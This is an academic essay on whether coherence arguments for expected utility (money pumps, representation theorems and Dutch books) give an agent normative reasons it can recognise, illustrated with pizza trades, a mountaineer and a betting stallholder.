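# Do coherence arguments for expected utility give an agent reasons it can recognise?

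## What is a coherence argument, and what would make it a reason for the agent?

A coherence argument is an argument that an agent's preferences and beliefs should follow certain formal rules, because an agent that breaks them is inconsistent, open to exploitation, or worse off than it need be. The rules belong to expected utility theory, the standard account in economics and philosophy of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person, though AI researchers apply the same arguments to machines.

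In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how much a person wants something by the gambles they would swap for it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known set of rules in 1944, and Leonard Savage published a version in 1954 that covers beliefs as well as desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) cites a 1955 paper as an early source for the argument that circular preferences lead to sure losses.

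Coherence concerns only how attitudes fit together, so someone who loves pineapple on pizza and someone who loathes it can both be coherent. This is much of what makes coherence arguments attractive, because an argument with no premise about what is worth wanting might persuade anybody. But without such a premise, it is unclear what in the agent the argument appeals to.

### Preferences and expected utility

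A preference is a comparative attitude in which the agent ranks one option above, below or level with another. Some economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains the choice. The second view suits a question about reasons because the agent can reconsider a judgement. X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, X ∼ Y means that it is indifferent between them, and X ≽ Y means that it likes X at least as much as Y.

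Many options have more than one possible outcome. Such an option is called a prospect, or lottery, and each outcome has a probability or a state of the world attached to it. When the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, philosophers call them credences and measure them from 0 to 1. Credences should follow the laws of probability. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that a coin will land heads and 0.7 that it will land tails breaks those laws, because the two numbers should add up to 1.

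The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, describes an agent wondering whether to spend a year on a boat in the Caribbean. The agent's credence that the boat is seaworthy is 0.5. For this agent, a year on a seaworthy boat has utility 200, a year on a storm-damaged one has utility 20, and staying at home has utility 100 either way.

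Boat: 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110

Home: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

Expected utility theory favours the boat.

Theorists can construct numbers like the 200 and the 20 from a person's preferences. The numbers are not amounts of money, and they need not be amounts of pleasure. Suppose someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. A theorist can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1, then look for a lottery between the two that the person likes exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. But the method works only if the person's preferences are consistent enough for one set of numbers to fit them all.

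### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern made "well enough" precise. They proved that one can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences over lotteries satisfy four conditions, the axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) states them compactly in *There are no coherence theorems*. Below, X, Y and Z are any lotteries, and pX + (1−p)Z is the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

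Completeness is the condition that the agent can compare any two lotteries:

X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.

Someone violates completeness if they have no ranking, not even a tie, between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Thornley distinguishes this from indifference by adding a dollar to the egg. An indifferent person would now prefer the egg, since even a tiny bonus breaks an exact tie, but a person with a gap in their preferences may still have no preference either way.

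Transitivity is the condition that rankings carry over:

if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

Someone breaks it who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion.

Independence concerns mixtures. If the agent prefers X to Y, blending each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, should leave the preference as it was:

if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

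Many people break this one. Offered a certain million dollars or a 90% chance of five million, they take the certain million. Offered a 50% chance of one million or a 45% chance of five million, they go for the five. Yet the second pair is the first pair with a coin toss beforehand, where one side of the coin means no prize. No utilities fit both choices. If winning nothing has utility 0, and one and five million have utilities u₁ and u₅, the first choice requires u₁ > 0.9u₅. The second requires 0.45u₅ > 0.5u₁, which simplifies to the reverse, 0.9u₅ > u₁. This pattern is a version of the Allais paradox, named after the French economist Maurice Allais.

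Continuity, finally, excludes outcomes so good or so bad that the slightest chance of them swamps everything else:

if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z.

A person violates the continuity axiom if they like gaining ten dollars but would refuse every gamble between ten dollars and death, however small the chance of dying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who claim to have these preferences would presumably still cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

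There is no settled view of which axioms are safe. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) treats independence as the axiom that contributes most of the structure and the other three as relatively uncontroversial. Yet many philosophers object to completeness, because they think rationality governs the judgements a person holds and does not require a judgement about everything. So "incoherent" covers a range of conditions, from circular preferences, which look odd at once, to having no judgement about how an egg and a photo album compare.

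### The pizza trades

The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the circle of toppings a price in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The diner's preferences are

onion ≻ pineapple ≻ mushroom ≻ onion.

The diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza. Someone offers to replace it with pineapple for one penny, and the diner pays. Before the pineapple slice arrives, the diner accepts a free swap to onion, and then another free swap from onion to mushroom. The diner ends up with the original mushroom slice and one penny less.

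Each swap, taken alone, replaced a slice with one the diner liked better. But decision theorists would call the whole series dominated, which means that it is no better than some available alternative in any state of the world and worse in at least one. Here the alternative was to make no swaps and keep the penny.

The pizza story is a simple relative of the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable by the agent's preferences, that leaves the agent worse off than it could have been. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson requires that the agent know every coming offer in advance, since losing to somebody who knows more than you do isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. The pizza story doesn't meet this standard, because the diner hears of the offers one at a time.

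Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the diner should prefer any particular topping. The three toppings have six possible strict rankings, and a diner with any of them would not pay for a series of swaps that ends where it began. His one assumption about what the diner wants, made in a footnote, is that the diner would rather have more money than less. To readers who ask why it is bad that somebody else now has the penny, he suggests thinking instead of the time spent swapping, which is lost to everyone. Whether the loss gives the diner grounds for complaint is a separate question, which depends on what counts as a ground for complaint.

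### An observer's verdict and an agent's reason

Someone at the next table who has watched all this could correctly report that the diner is exploitable. She could also use that fact to predict what the diner will do next, or to make a little money. She doesn't have to ask what the diner thinks to do any of this.

Researchers use coherence in this way when they test AI systems. The paper *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes two checks. The first is whether some set of bets (a Dutch book) would guarantee a loss for a model that bets according to its own stated probabilities. The second is whether any utility function could account for the model's choices under various budgets. An examiner can do both checks using only the model's answers.

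Thoma distinguishes using expected utility theory to judge whether someone acted rationally from using it to guide one's own decisions. She points out that the theory could be a good standard for judging but a poor guide, because people who are bad at working out expected utilities may do better with rules of thumb. Her point is about how people decide, but a similar one applies to reasons. An observer can correctly apply a correct standard without giving the person who fails it a reason they can recognise.

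The kind of reason that counts with that person is a normative reason, a consideration in favour of an attitude or an action. Philosophers distinguish it from a motivating reason, which explains why somebody acted. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), a couple is deciding where to eat. A restaurant's doughnut-sized onion rings count in favour of going, and its awful parking counts against. The pizza diner has a motivating reason for every swap, namely that the next topping sounded better. A coherence argument has to supply a normative reason for having different preferences.

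This gap is easy to miss because writers draw different conclusions from the same trades. Thornley observes that philosophers usually conclude that agents are rationally required to satisfy an axiom, while people who work on AI safety conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. The second conclusion is a prediction, and it could come true of agents that never had a reason to change. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace asks how the arguments could affect any creature, given that they will not "fly in from the platonic realm". The routes she lists include incentives for the agent itself to reform and pressure on whatever process produces the agent, such as a designer who wants a successful product. Only the first bears on what the agent has reason to do.

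### Internal and external reasons

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), distinguished two readings of the statement that someone has a reason to do something. The statement is false on the internal reading unless the action would serve some motive the person has, but on the external reading it can be true whatever the person's motives are. His example is Owen Wingrave, the hero of a Henry James story, whose family insists that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and reflecting on what he cares about would not lead him to enlist. If his family still claims there is a reason for him to enlist, they must mean an external one.

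Internal reasons are based on more than whims. Williams counted loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation among a person's motives, along with desires, and he thought people could be mistaken about their own reasons. A man who wants a gin and tonic, and is holding a bottle of petrol that he takes for gin, has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, though he thinks he has. A person can also have a reason without knowing it, provided they could reach it by deliberating soundly from their existing motives. Williams understood deliberation broadly, to include imagining an outcome more vividly, finding an order in which to satisfy two ends, and deciding which of two conflicting ends matters more. Coherence arguments can contribute to this kind of deliberation. The pizza diner may never have compared the three swaps, and an argument that sets them side by side might reveal a reason the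 diner had all along.

Williams suspected that external reason statements are false or confused, and he called it "bluff" to accuse people of irrationality on the basis of them. Many philosophers disagree, often because they want to be able to say that a man with monstrous desires has reason not to act on them. They may be right, and there may even be external reasons to be coherent. But an agent could hardly recognise something as a reason if it could never arrive at it by thinking from its own ends and beliefs, so the internal reading is the standard for the question of recognition. Some philosophers tie an agent's reasons to what the agent would be moved to do if it were fully rational. Here "fully rational" must not already mean "obeys the axioms", because then every agent would have a reason to be coherent by definition.

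### Three questions

Applied to the pizza diner, this standard comes down to three questions, and they apply equally to any other coherence argument.

1. Can the agent see the defect in its own terms? An economist may object that the diner's preferences do not form an ordering, but the diner may never have wanted an ordering. Something has to look wrong by the agent's own lights, that is, judged by the ends and beliefs it already has. For the diner, the likeliest candidate is a comparison of the last moment with the first: same slice, less money.

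2. Does something the agent already cares about count against the defect? For the diner this might be the penny, or the wasted time. A diner who cared about neither, or who enjoyed keeping the waiter busy, would need some other consideration.

3. Does that consideration favour becoming more coherent over becoming less so, or over leaving things alone? The diner can break the circle at any of three places. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, stresses that every such repair sacrifices a preference the agent really had. The diner could also write off the penny and carry on as before. Minding the loss is one thing, and having reason to settle on one of six rankings is another.

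An agent that wanted to be coherent would easily answer yes to all three questions. Any violation of the axioms, once noticed, would frustrate something it wanted, and revising its preferences would fix that. The arguments may even bind only agents with this goal, since nothing else an agent cares about might count against the defect, or count enough. But that would weaken the arguments considerably, because their appeal was that they seemed to apply to every agent, whatever its goals. Carlsmith also points out that a bare preference for coherence is one value among many, to be weighed against the rest, whereas defenders of the axioms generally want a hard constraint. Even a diner who wanted to be consistent could keep circular preferences about toppings if they cared more about the toppings than about consistency.

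## What does a representation theorem say to an agent whose preferences break the axioms?

No set of utilities fits the pizza diner's preferences, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion. A representation theorem is a proof that one can describe preferences satisfying certain axioms as maximising expected utility. Many philosophers and economists have treated such proofs as the foundation of decision theory. But the diner might reasonably ask why anyone should want utilities to fit their preferences.

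### Von Neumann and Morgenstern: from lotteries to utilities

If an agent has a complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options, a theorist can represent it with any numbers in the right order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why such numbers are no help with gambles. Suppose one coin toss is between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, with an average of 3, and another is between outcomes numbered 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5. The best outcome could just as well be numbered 10, which would raise the second average to 5. To compare gambles, a theorist needs numbers that measure how far apart the outcomes are.

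Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the distances between utilities from preferences over lotteries. Suppose a mountaineer ranks four outcomes, from best to worst: reaching the summit, staying in camp, turning back halfway, and getting frostbite. The summit has a utility of 1 and frostbite a utility of 0. If she likes camp exactly as much as a lottery with a 90% chance of the summit and a 10% chance of frostbite, camp has a utility of 0.9. If she likes turning back exactly as much as a lottery with an 80% chance of the summit and a 20% chance of frostbite, turning back has a utility of 0.8.

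Now take a gamble she has never considered, an attempt with a 60% chance of the summit, a 35% chance of turning back and a 5% chance of frostbite:

Attempt: 0.6 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.88

Camp: 0.9

She should stay in camp if her preferences satisfy the axioms. Continuity guarantees that she likes some lottery exactly as much as staying in camp. Independence lets the theorist replace "turning back" with a lottery she likes equally well, which turns the attempt into an 88% chance of the summit and a 12% chance of frostbite. It also implies that she prefers a 90% chance of the summit to an 88% chance. Transitivity links these comparisons, and completeness ensures that she has them.

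The theorem gives a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit, so another climber could have the same utilities and regard the summit as only the least bad of several bad outcomes. The theorem also makes strong assumptions, namely that the agent has preferences over every mixture of the outcomes and that the lotteries have known probabilities.

### Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey: credences from preferences

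A real mountaineer has no such probabilities. She may have weather statistics, but she must judge for herself how well they apply to today. Savage's theorem deals with cases like this. Its options are acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Lara Buchak, in her chapter on decision theory for the *Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy*, gives Savage's example of breaking a sixth egg into an omelette. The cook eats a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, and has to throw the whole omelette away if it is rotten.

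Savage recovered credences as well as utilities from the agent's ranking of acts. If the mountaineer would rather win a prize if it snows than win the same prize if it doesn't, she presumably thinks snow more likely. For this to work, her preferences must satisfy six axioms. Her ranking of acts must be complete and transitive. When two acts have the same outcome in some states, she must ignore those states in comparing the acts. This is the sure-thing principle, which plays much the same role as independence. She must rank outcomes the same way whatever the state, and the size of the prize must not affect which event she would rather bet on. The last two axioms look less like demands of rationality. She must not be indifferent between all acts, and the states must be divisible into ever less probable ones, as they would be by an endless series of coin tosses.

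Savage derived from these axioms a single probability function and a utility function unique up to the choice of zero and unit. But his agent has to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones. One of the encyclopedia's examples is an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. It is hard to see what mistake someone makes by having no opinion about that act.

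The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided absurd acts by making propositions the objects of both belief and desire. "I attempt the summit" is a proposition, and its desirability is an average over the ways it could come true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

Here the pᵢ are the different ways for p to be true, and P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of each given p. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem in the 1960s. It assumes complete, transitive and continuous preferences over an endlessly divisible set of propositions, and two further axioms. Averaging requires that, when p and q exclude each other, "p or q" is neither better than both nor worse than both. Impartiality is more technical. In effect, it requires that if two equally desirable propositions count as equally probable in one comparison, they do so in every comparison. Jeffrey wrote candidly of this axiom: "The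 axiom is there because we need it". Even with these assumptions, Bolker's result is weaker than Savage's, since the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more likely.

### From a description to a reason

Each theorem has the form "if your preferences satisfy these axioms, a theorist can describe you this way". Von Neumann and Morgenstern's also holds in reverse, so an agent who breaks one of their axioms can infer that no utility function represents its preferences, but this only restates the fact that it breaks an axiom. People who take the certain million in the Allais case, and then gamble on the five million, were not trying to have a utility function. If they have a reason to change, it must come from whatever is wrong with breaking independence, which the proof doesn't identify. People who already accept all the axioms can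 learn from the theorem what else they have committed themselves to.

The argument has a further gap, even for agents who satisfy the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, set out the usual argument as follows. Our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. If they do, a theorist can represent us as maximising expected utility. So we ought to maximise expected utility. They reply that the argument is invalid, because its premises support only the conclusion that we ought to be representable as maximisers. An agent can be representable as a maximiser without being one, just as a cash machine can be represented as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic.

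In one of their examples, a man called Jones has an aged single malt in front of him. Given his actual beliefs and desires, drinking it has the highest expected utility, but he prefers to pour it down the sink, and does. Jones has broken no axiom as long as his preferences as a whole match those of some possible puritan. Yet he could recognise his mistake more easily than most people who do break an axiom, because he wanted the whisky.

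Defenders can close the gap by assuming that the credences and utilities in the representation are the ones the agent really has. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption is either unsupported or trivial. As a claim about psychology, it has no evidence behind it, because people regularly violate the axioms and nobody has studied the minds of people who never do. For example, many shoppers would cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. If the assumption is instead a definition of "credence" and "utility", then anyone who has them automatically maximises expected utility, and anyone who breaks the axioms has neither. The rule "maximise expected utility" would then apply only to agents who could not fail to follow it.

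A more cautious defender might conclude only that we should act as if we were maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this just restates the argument's first premise, that we should satisfy the axioms, so the theorem is superfluous. I think they are right that the theorem adds no justification, but it can still help us work out what the axioms imply in a particular case, as it did for the mountaineer.

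### Preferences that fit more than one state of mind

The representation is not the only one available, either. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences satisfying the axioms also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg give a formula that shows how. Take each of an agent's credences p and replace it with

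b = 1/(1 − p) − 2,

with certainty becoming infinity. A credence of 0 becomes −1, a credence of 0.5 becomes 0, and a credence of 0.9 becomes 8. For a fair coin, heads gets 0, tails gets 0, and "heads or tails" gets infinity, so the numbers don't add up as probabilities must. But suppose the agent weights each utility by 1 − 1/(b + 2), which converts b back into p. This agent makes exactly the same choices as an expected utility maximiser. Meacham and Weisberg use the point against the philosopher David Christensen, who tried to derive the probability laws from the axioms plus a principle about which bets a believer ought to prefer.

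One could reply that b and p describe the same state of mind on different scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* treats this as a question that anyone who believes in real credences has to answer. Zynda answers that only the ordering is real. An agent can find one thing more likely than another, but "much more likely" describes nothing in its mind. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. Most people asked to stake a prize on either 2 + 2 = 4 or George W. Bush being an alien would choose at once, but they would hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The size of the difference in confidence seems to explain the hesitation, but an ordering doesn't represent that size.

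### What utilities are, and who can use the advice

A similar dispute about utilities affects what decision theory can advise. Some philosophers think that a utility measures something in the agent's mind, such as the strength of a desire. Others think that it is just a convenient way to summarise preferences. Buchak distinguishes two corresponding readings of the rule to maximise expected utility. One is "Given your utility function, maximize its expectation", and the other is "Be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize". Only the second is equivalent to satisfying the axioms.

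Jones violates the first rule but satisfies the second. The pizza diner violates the second, but that rule doesn't determine which of the three preferences the diner should drop. If the diner really has desires of different strengths, and likes onion best and mushroom least, the first rule picks out the preference for mushroom over onion as the one to drop. The diner could recognise this advice because it appeals to what the diner already wants. On the bookkeeping view, there are no underlying desires to appeal to.

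Still, believing that desires are real doesn't settle how to satisfy them when the outcome is uncertain. A cautious agent might weight the worst outcome by more than its probability, and would need an argument for using the probability-weighted average instead. The advice must also be based on what the agent believes because, as a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out, facts about what is good cannot guide people who don't know them.

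Martin Peterson objects that the standard theory gives no guidance, because it starts from preferences between risky acts, and choosing between risky acts is what the agent wanted help with. The post *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* quotes his example of a forty-year-old woman wondering whether to divorce her husband. The standard theory would have her work out her preferences over a very large set of risky acts, including the divorce, and then check them for consistency. If they are consistent, she may act on them. But this requires her to know already whether she prefers to divorce, which is what she wanted help deciding.

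Peterson (2008), in *Non-Bayesian Decision Theory*, proposes to derive preferences between acts from probabilities and utilities for outcomes, rather than the reverse. This requires some way to get the utilities. Peterson suggests using people's uncertainty about their own choices, so that someone who thinks they are twice as likely to pick salmon as tuna gives salmon twice the utility. A commenter on the post objected with an example. Suppose someone is as likely to choose a certain photo as $30, and three times as likely to choose the photo as $20. By Peterson's method $30 has three times the utility of $20, which implies a one-in-four chance that this person would take $20 over $30, and nobody expects that of themselves. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* instead starts from the requirement to prefer dominant options and adds conditions under which an agent should be indifferent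 between acts. This approach would suit someone who has credences before they have preferences.

The best reply to Peterson is that people usually start with some clear preferences but not a full set, and they can use the axioms to work out the harder comparisons from the clear ones. The mountaineer knew how she ranked camp and turning back against simple gambles, and those two judgements settled a three-way gamble she had found confusing. Similarly, the woman considering divorce might be sure how she ranks a lonely year against a bitter one but unsure about the decision as a whole. Her preferences don't have to be complete, either. According to the encyclopedia, most decision theorists ask only that a person's preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that one could fill the gaps without breaking the other requirements.

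The axioms can also expose a conflict. If the mountaineer works through the calculation and still prefers the attempt, she must either revise at least one of her judgements or reject an axiom. She may discover that she had exaggerated her dislike of turning back. This sort of deliberation is useful, and Williams thought it could uncover a reason. But it helps only those who accept the axioms used in the calculation. A climber who minds how risks combine, as many people seem to in the Allais case, could see the result as a reason to distrust independence.

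### Demski's ranking of the axioms

The question is then which axioms an agent has grounds to accept. In 2017 the AI researcher Abram Demski ranked axioms by the kind of support they have. At the top are axioms that leave an agent worse off if it breaks them. Next are axioms that are only intuitive, where breaking them seems wrong but need not have bad consequences. At the bottom are structural axioms, which theorists assume because the proof would fail without them.

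Demski put only one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, transitivity, in the top group, because of the money pump. He classed independence as intuitive, though he suspected that somebody could find a bad consequence of violating it, and a reader promptly suggested a series of trades to show one. He called continuity structural because he saw no appeal in it for anyone who didn't already expect the right answer to be expected utility. He first called completeness structural too, because requiring preferences to be extendible is weaker than requiring them to be complete, but later in the same essay he listed it among the intuitive axioms.

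He treated Bolker's axioms in the same way. He tentatively put averaging in the top group. An agent that valued "p or q" less than either p or q alone would pay to exchange it for whichever of the two was already true, and would get nothing for the payment. Impartiality and the endless divisibility of propositions are structural axioms.

For an agent asking why it should change, the justification for each axiom matters more than the theorem does. A bad consequence of violating an axiom can give the agent a reason if it minds that consequence. An intuition can give it a reason only if the agent shares the intuition. If an axiom is there to make the proof easier, that is a reason only for the person writing the proof. Since each theorem needs all its axioms, the case for being an expected utility maximiser is only as strong as the case for the least supported axiom. An agent could accept transitivity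 because of the money pump and still have no reason to accept continuity.

Demski also found the usual way of combining the arguments circular. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts with gambles that obey the laws of probability and derives expected utility. The Dutch book argument starts with an agent that bets by expected utility, using credences that may not be probabilities, and derives the laws of probability. Somebody who accepts either expected utility or the laws of probability can derive the other, but the arguments give somebody who doubts both no reason to accept either. Savage's theorem avoids the circle by deriving credences and utilities together, but it needs the structural axioms and the absurd acts. Demski hoped instead to extend the Dutch book and money pump arguments to most of the axioms he had classed as intuitive, though he did not expect this to work for the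 structural ones.

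## What does a Dutch book show the person who would take the bets?

The pizza diner lost a penny through circular preferences, and people can lose money through their credences in much the same way. Suppose a stallholder has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. A bookmaker offers her two tickets, one that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. She prices each ticket by multiplying the prize by her credence that it will win, so she pays 60 cents for each.

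| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain | +40 cents | −60 cents |
| Ticket on no rain | −60 cents | +40 cents |
| Both tickets | −20 cents | −20 cents |

She has spent $1.20, and exactly one ticket will pay. This is a Dutch book, because she finds each bet acceptable but loses money whatever the weather. The bookmaker needs to know her credences to arrange it, but nothing about the weather.

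### The theorem and its converse

Ramsey remarked in 1926, almost in passing, that anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could have a book made against them. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti went further and identified a degree of belief with a betting quotient, which is the price a person thinks fair for a bet, divided by the prize. The Dutch book theorem is that if someone's betting quotients break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss to one side.

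The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe for each law. Credences must lie between 0 and 1, and someone with a quotient of 1.1 would pay $1.10 for a ticket that can never return more than a dollar. Logical truths must have a credence of 1, and someone who gives one of them 0.9 would sell for 90 cents a ticket that is bound to cost them a dollar. Finally, if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" must be the sum of the credences in A and in B. If it is less than the sum, the bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on A and a ticket on B, and buys from the agent a ticket on "A or B". The payouts cancel, and the agent is left with a loss of

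Q(A) + Q(B) − Q(A or B),

where Q is the agent's betting quotient. For the stallholder this is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. If the credence in "A or B" is more than the sum, the bookmaker reverses all three trades.

John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that if betting quotients obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. When credences are probabilities, each bet at the matching price has an expected value of zero, and so does any combination of them. No combination can lose in every case, because its expected value would then be below zero. The Dutch book argument needs this converse, because a threat of sure loss is no reason to obey the laws if people who obey them face the same threat.

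### Will she lose any money?

The most obvious reason the theorem could give the stallholder is the loss of 20 cents, since she presumably likes money. But she can refuse to bet, and she may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to take advantage of her. She might also dislike gambling, or share what Ramsey called a "reluctance to bother with trifles". Even if somebody forced her to name odds and bet at them, she would lose the 20 cents only if her opponent took the right side of each bet.

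Some ordinary decisions are much like bets, though. Suppose a supplier offers her a stock of umbrellas for $55, which she could sell for $100 if it rains but would have to throw away if it doesn't. Another supplier offers her ice cream for $55, which would bring in $100 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. By her credences, each order is worth $60. If she places both, she spends $110 and takes in $100 whatever the weather, though nobody has set out to exploit her. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, starts from the idea that credences are supposed to help us make good decisions, and that they do this badly if they would lead us to a certain bad outcome in some choice we might face.

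The stallholder could still avoid the loss by adding up the two orders before she places them. She would see that she was about to pay $110 for a guaranteed $100, and she could drop one order without changing her mind about the weather.

### Pricing bets singly and together

To rule this out, the argument also needs the package principle as a premise. As *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) formulates it, an agent who ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for both together. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that the value of a combination need not equal the sum of the values of its parts.

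Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, illustrates the objection with a man who has $2. The bus home costs $1, but he would rather take a cab for $6. He would risk a dollar to win $6 if a die shows a six, and he would take the same bet on a five. But he won't take both, because he would have to walk if he lost both.

Armendt replies that the example works only because dollars are a poor measure of what the man cares about. We can imagine bets that pay in units of value instead, with the walk home already counted. If someone still says that losing both bets is worse than the two losses added together, then doubling the size of a single bet should bother them in the same way, and their odds would vary with the stakes. Their credence in a six doesn't vary with the stakes, so these odds would be a bad guide to it. Armendt admits that his reply doesn't cover people who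 value a pair of bets at more than the sum of its parts.

The bus example wouldn't excuse the stallholder anyway, because the man's two bets can both lose, whereas one of her tickets always wins. She would need some other reason to value each ticket at 60 cents and the pair at a dollar. She might, for example, enjoy the suspense of owning only one ticket. But then her credence that each ticket will win could be 0.5, and she would be paying the extra 10 cents for the suspense.

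Schick's point still holds as a matter of logic, since no rule of consistency requires prices to add up. If the stallholder pays 60 cents for the first ticket and then offers only 40 for the second, she loses nothing. Even if the bets pay in units of value, being committed to a sure loss isn't necessarily irrational, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, citing the philosopher Patrick Maher.

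### Would she pay sixty cents in the first place?

Brian Hedden raised a different problem in 2013. The rule "multiply the prize by your credence" ignores the stallholder's credence that the ticket will lose. If she works out the expected utility of buying the rain ticket at a price of x dollars, she gets

0.6 × (1 − x) + 0.6 × (0 − x) = 0.6 − 1.2x,

which is positive only when x is below 0.5. So she should pay at most 50 cents a ticket. Two tickets would then cost her a dollar and return a dollar, and the Dutch book disappears.

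Pettigrew has two replies. The first is that both ways of pricing are permissible for someone with incoherent credences, and that credences are irrational if they even permit a sure loss. The simple rule does better in some cases. Suppose two people both give dry weather a credence of 0, but one gives rain 0.01 and the other 0.99. Hedden's calculation requires both to pay anything up to the full prize for a ticket on rain, which seems wrong for the first person. But this reply would hardly persuade the stallholder. If 50 cents is a permissible price, she can pay that and keep her credences.

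In his second reply, Pettigrew accepts Hedden's calculation and looks for a different kind of mistake. Suppose the stallholder must choose between two envelopes. One contains 90 cents if it rains and 91 cents if it doesn't, and the other contains a dollar. She is certain that it will either rain or not.

First envelope: 0.6 × 90 + 0.6 × 91 = 108.6 cents

Second envelope: 1 × 100 = 100 cents

She takes the first envelope and is worse off whatever the weather. Pettigrew proved that an agent who maximises expected utility avoids all such mistakes if and only if its credences are probabilities, or probabilities all scaled down by the same factor. For the scaled-down case, he relies on the simple pricing rule.

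The envelope example makes a better case than the ticket example because it involves only one choice, so it doesn't need the package principle, and the only thing the stallholder has to care about is money. She could recognise at once that the calculation went wrong, but the calculation combines her credences with a rule for using them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that an agent with incoherent credences must accept that rule at all. The stallholder could stop calculating and take the dollar because it is obviously more than 91 cents.

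### Sure gains

The philosopher Alan Hájek noticed that incoherent credences also make a guaranteed win possible. If 60 cents is a fair price for each ticket, the stallholder should be as willing to sell as to buy. If she sells both, she collects $1.20 and pays out a dollar. Someone could therefore construct a "Czech book" argument that she ought to break the laws of probability, since no set of fair bets guarantees a win for people who obey them.

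Hájek repairs the argument by considering every bet that is fair or better than fair. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would gladly buy both tickets at 40 cents each, for a certain profit of 20 cents. So when favourable bets are included, coherent people can have sure gains too, but only incoherent people can have sure losses.

This restores the asymmetry that the argument needs, but the stallholder's income depends on which bets people offer her. She would win against a profit-seeking bookmaker only if he made a mistake. If the town's bookmakers were generous or confused, her credences might make her money. Demski, too, later rejected arguments that rely on exploiting the agent.

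### One thing with two prices

Many defenders of Dutch books reply that the sure loss matters only as a sign that the person evaluates the same options inconsistently. Brian Skyrms reads Ramsey this way. In the passage where he mentions the book, Ramsey also called it absurd for a person's choice to depend on the form in which the options are offered. *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (Christensen 1996) quotes Skyrms's description of the probability laws as conditions for "the consistent evaluation of betting arrangements no matter how described".

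The stallholder's two tickets together guarantee one dollar, so they are equivalent to a one-dollar voucher. She would pay $1.20 for them as tickets but only $1 as a voucher, so a bookmaker can sell them to her as tickets and buy them back as a voucher. Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency" and thinks it is a flaw even if no bookmaker ever exploits it. The sure loss is a dramatic illustration of the flaw, which she would still have if she refused the bets.

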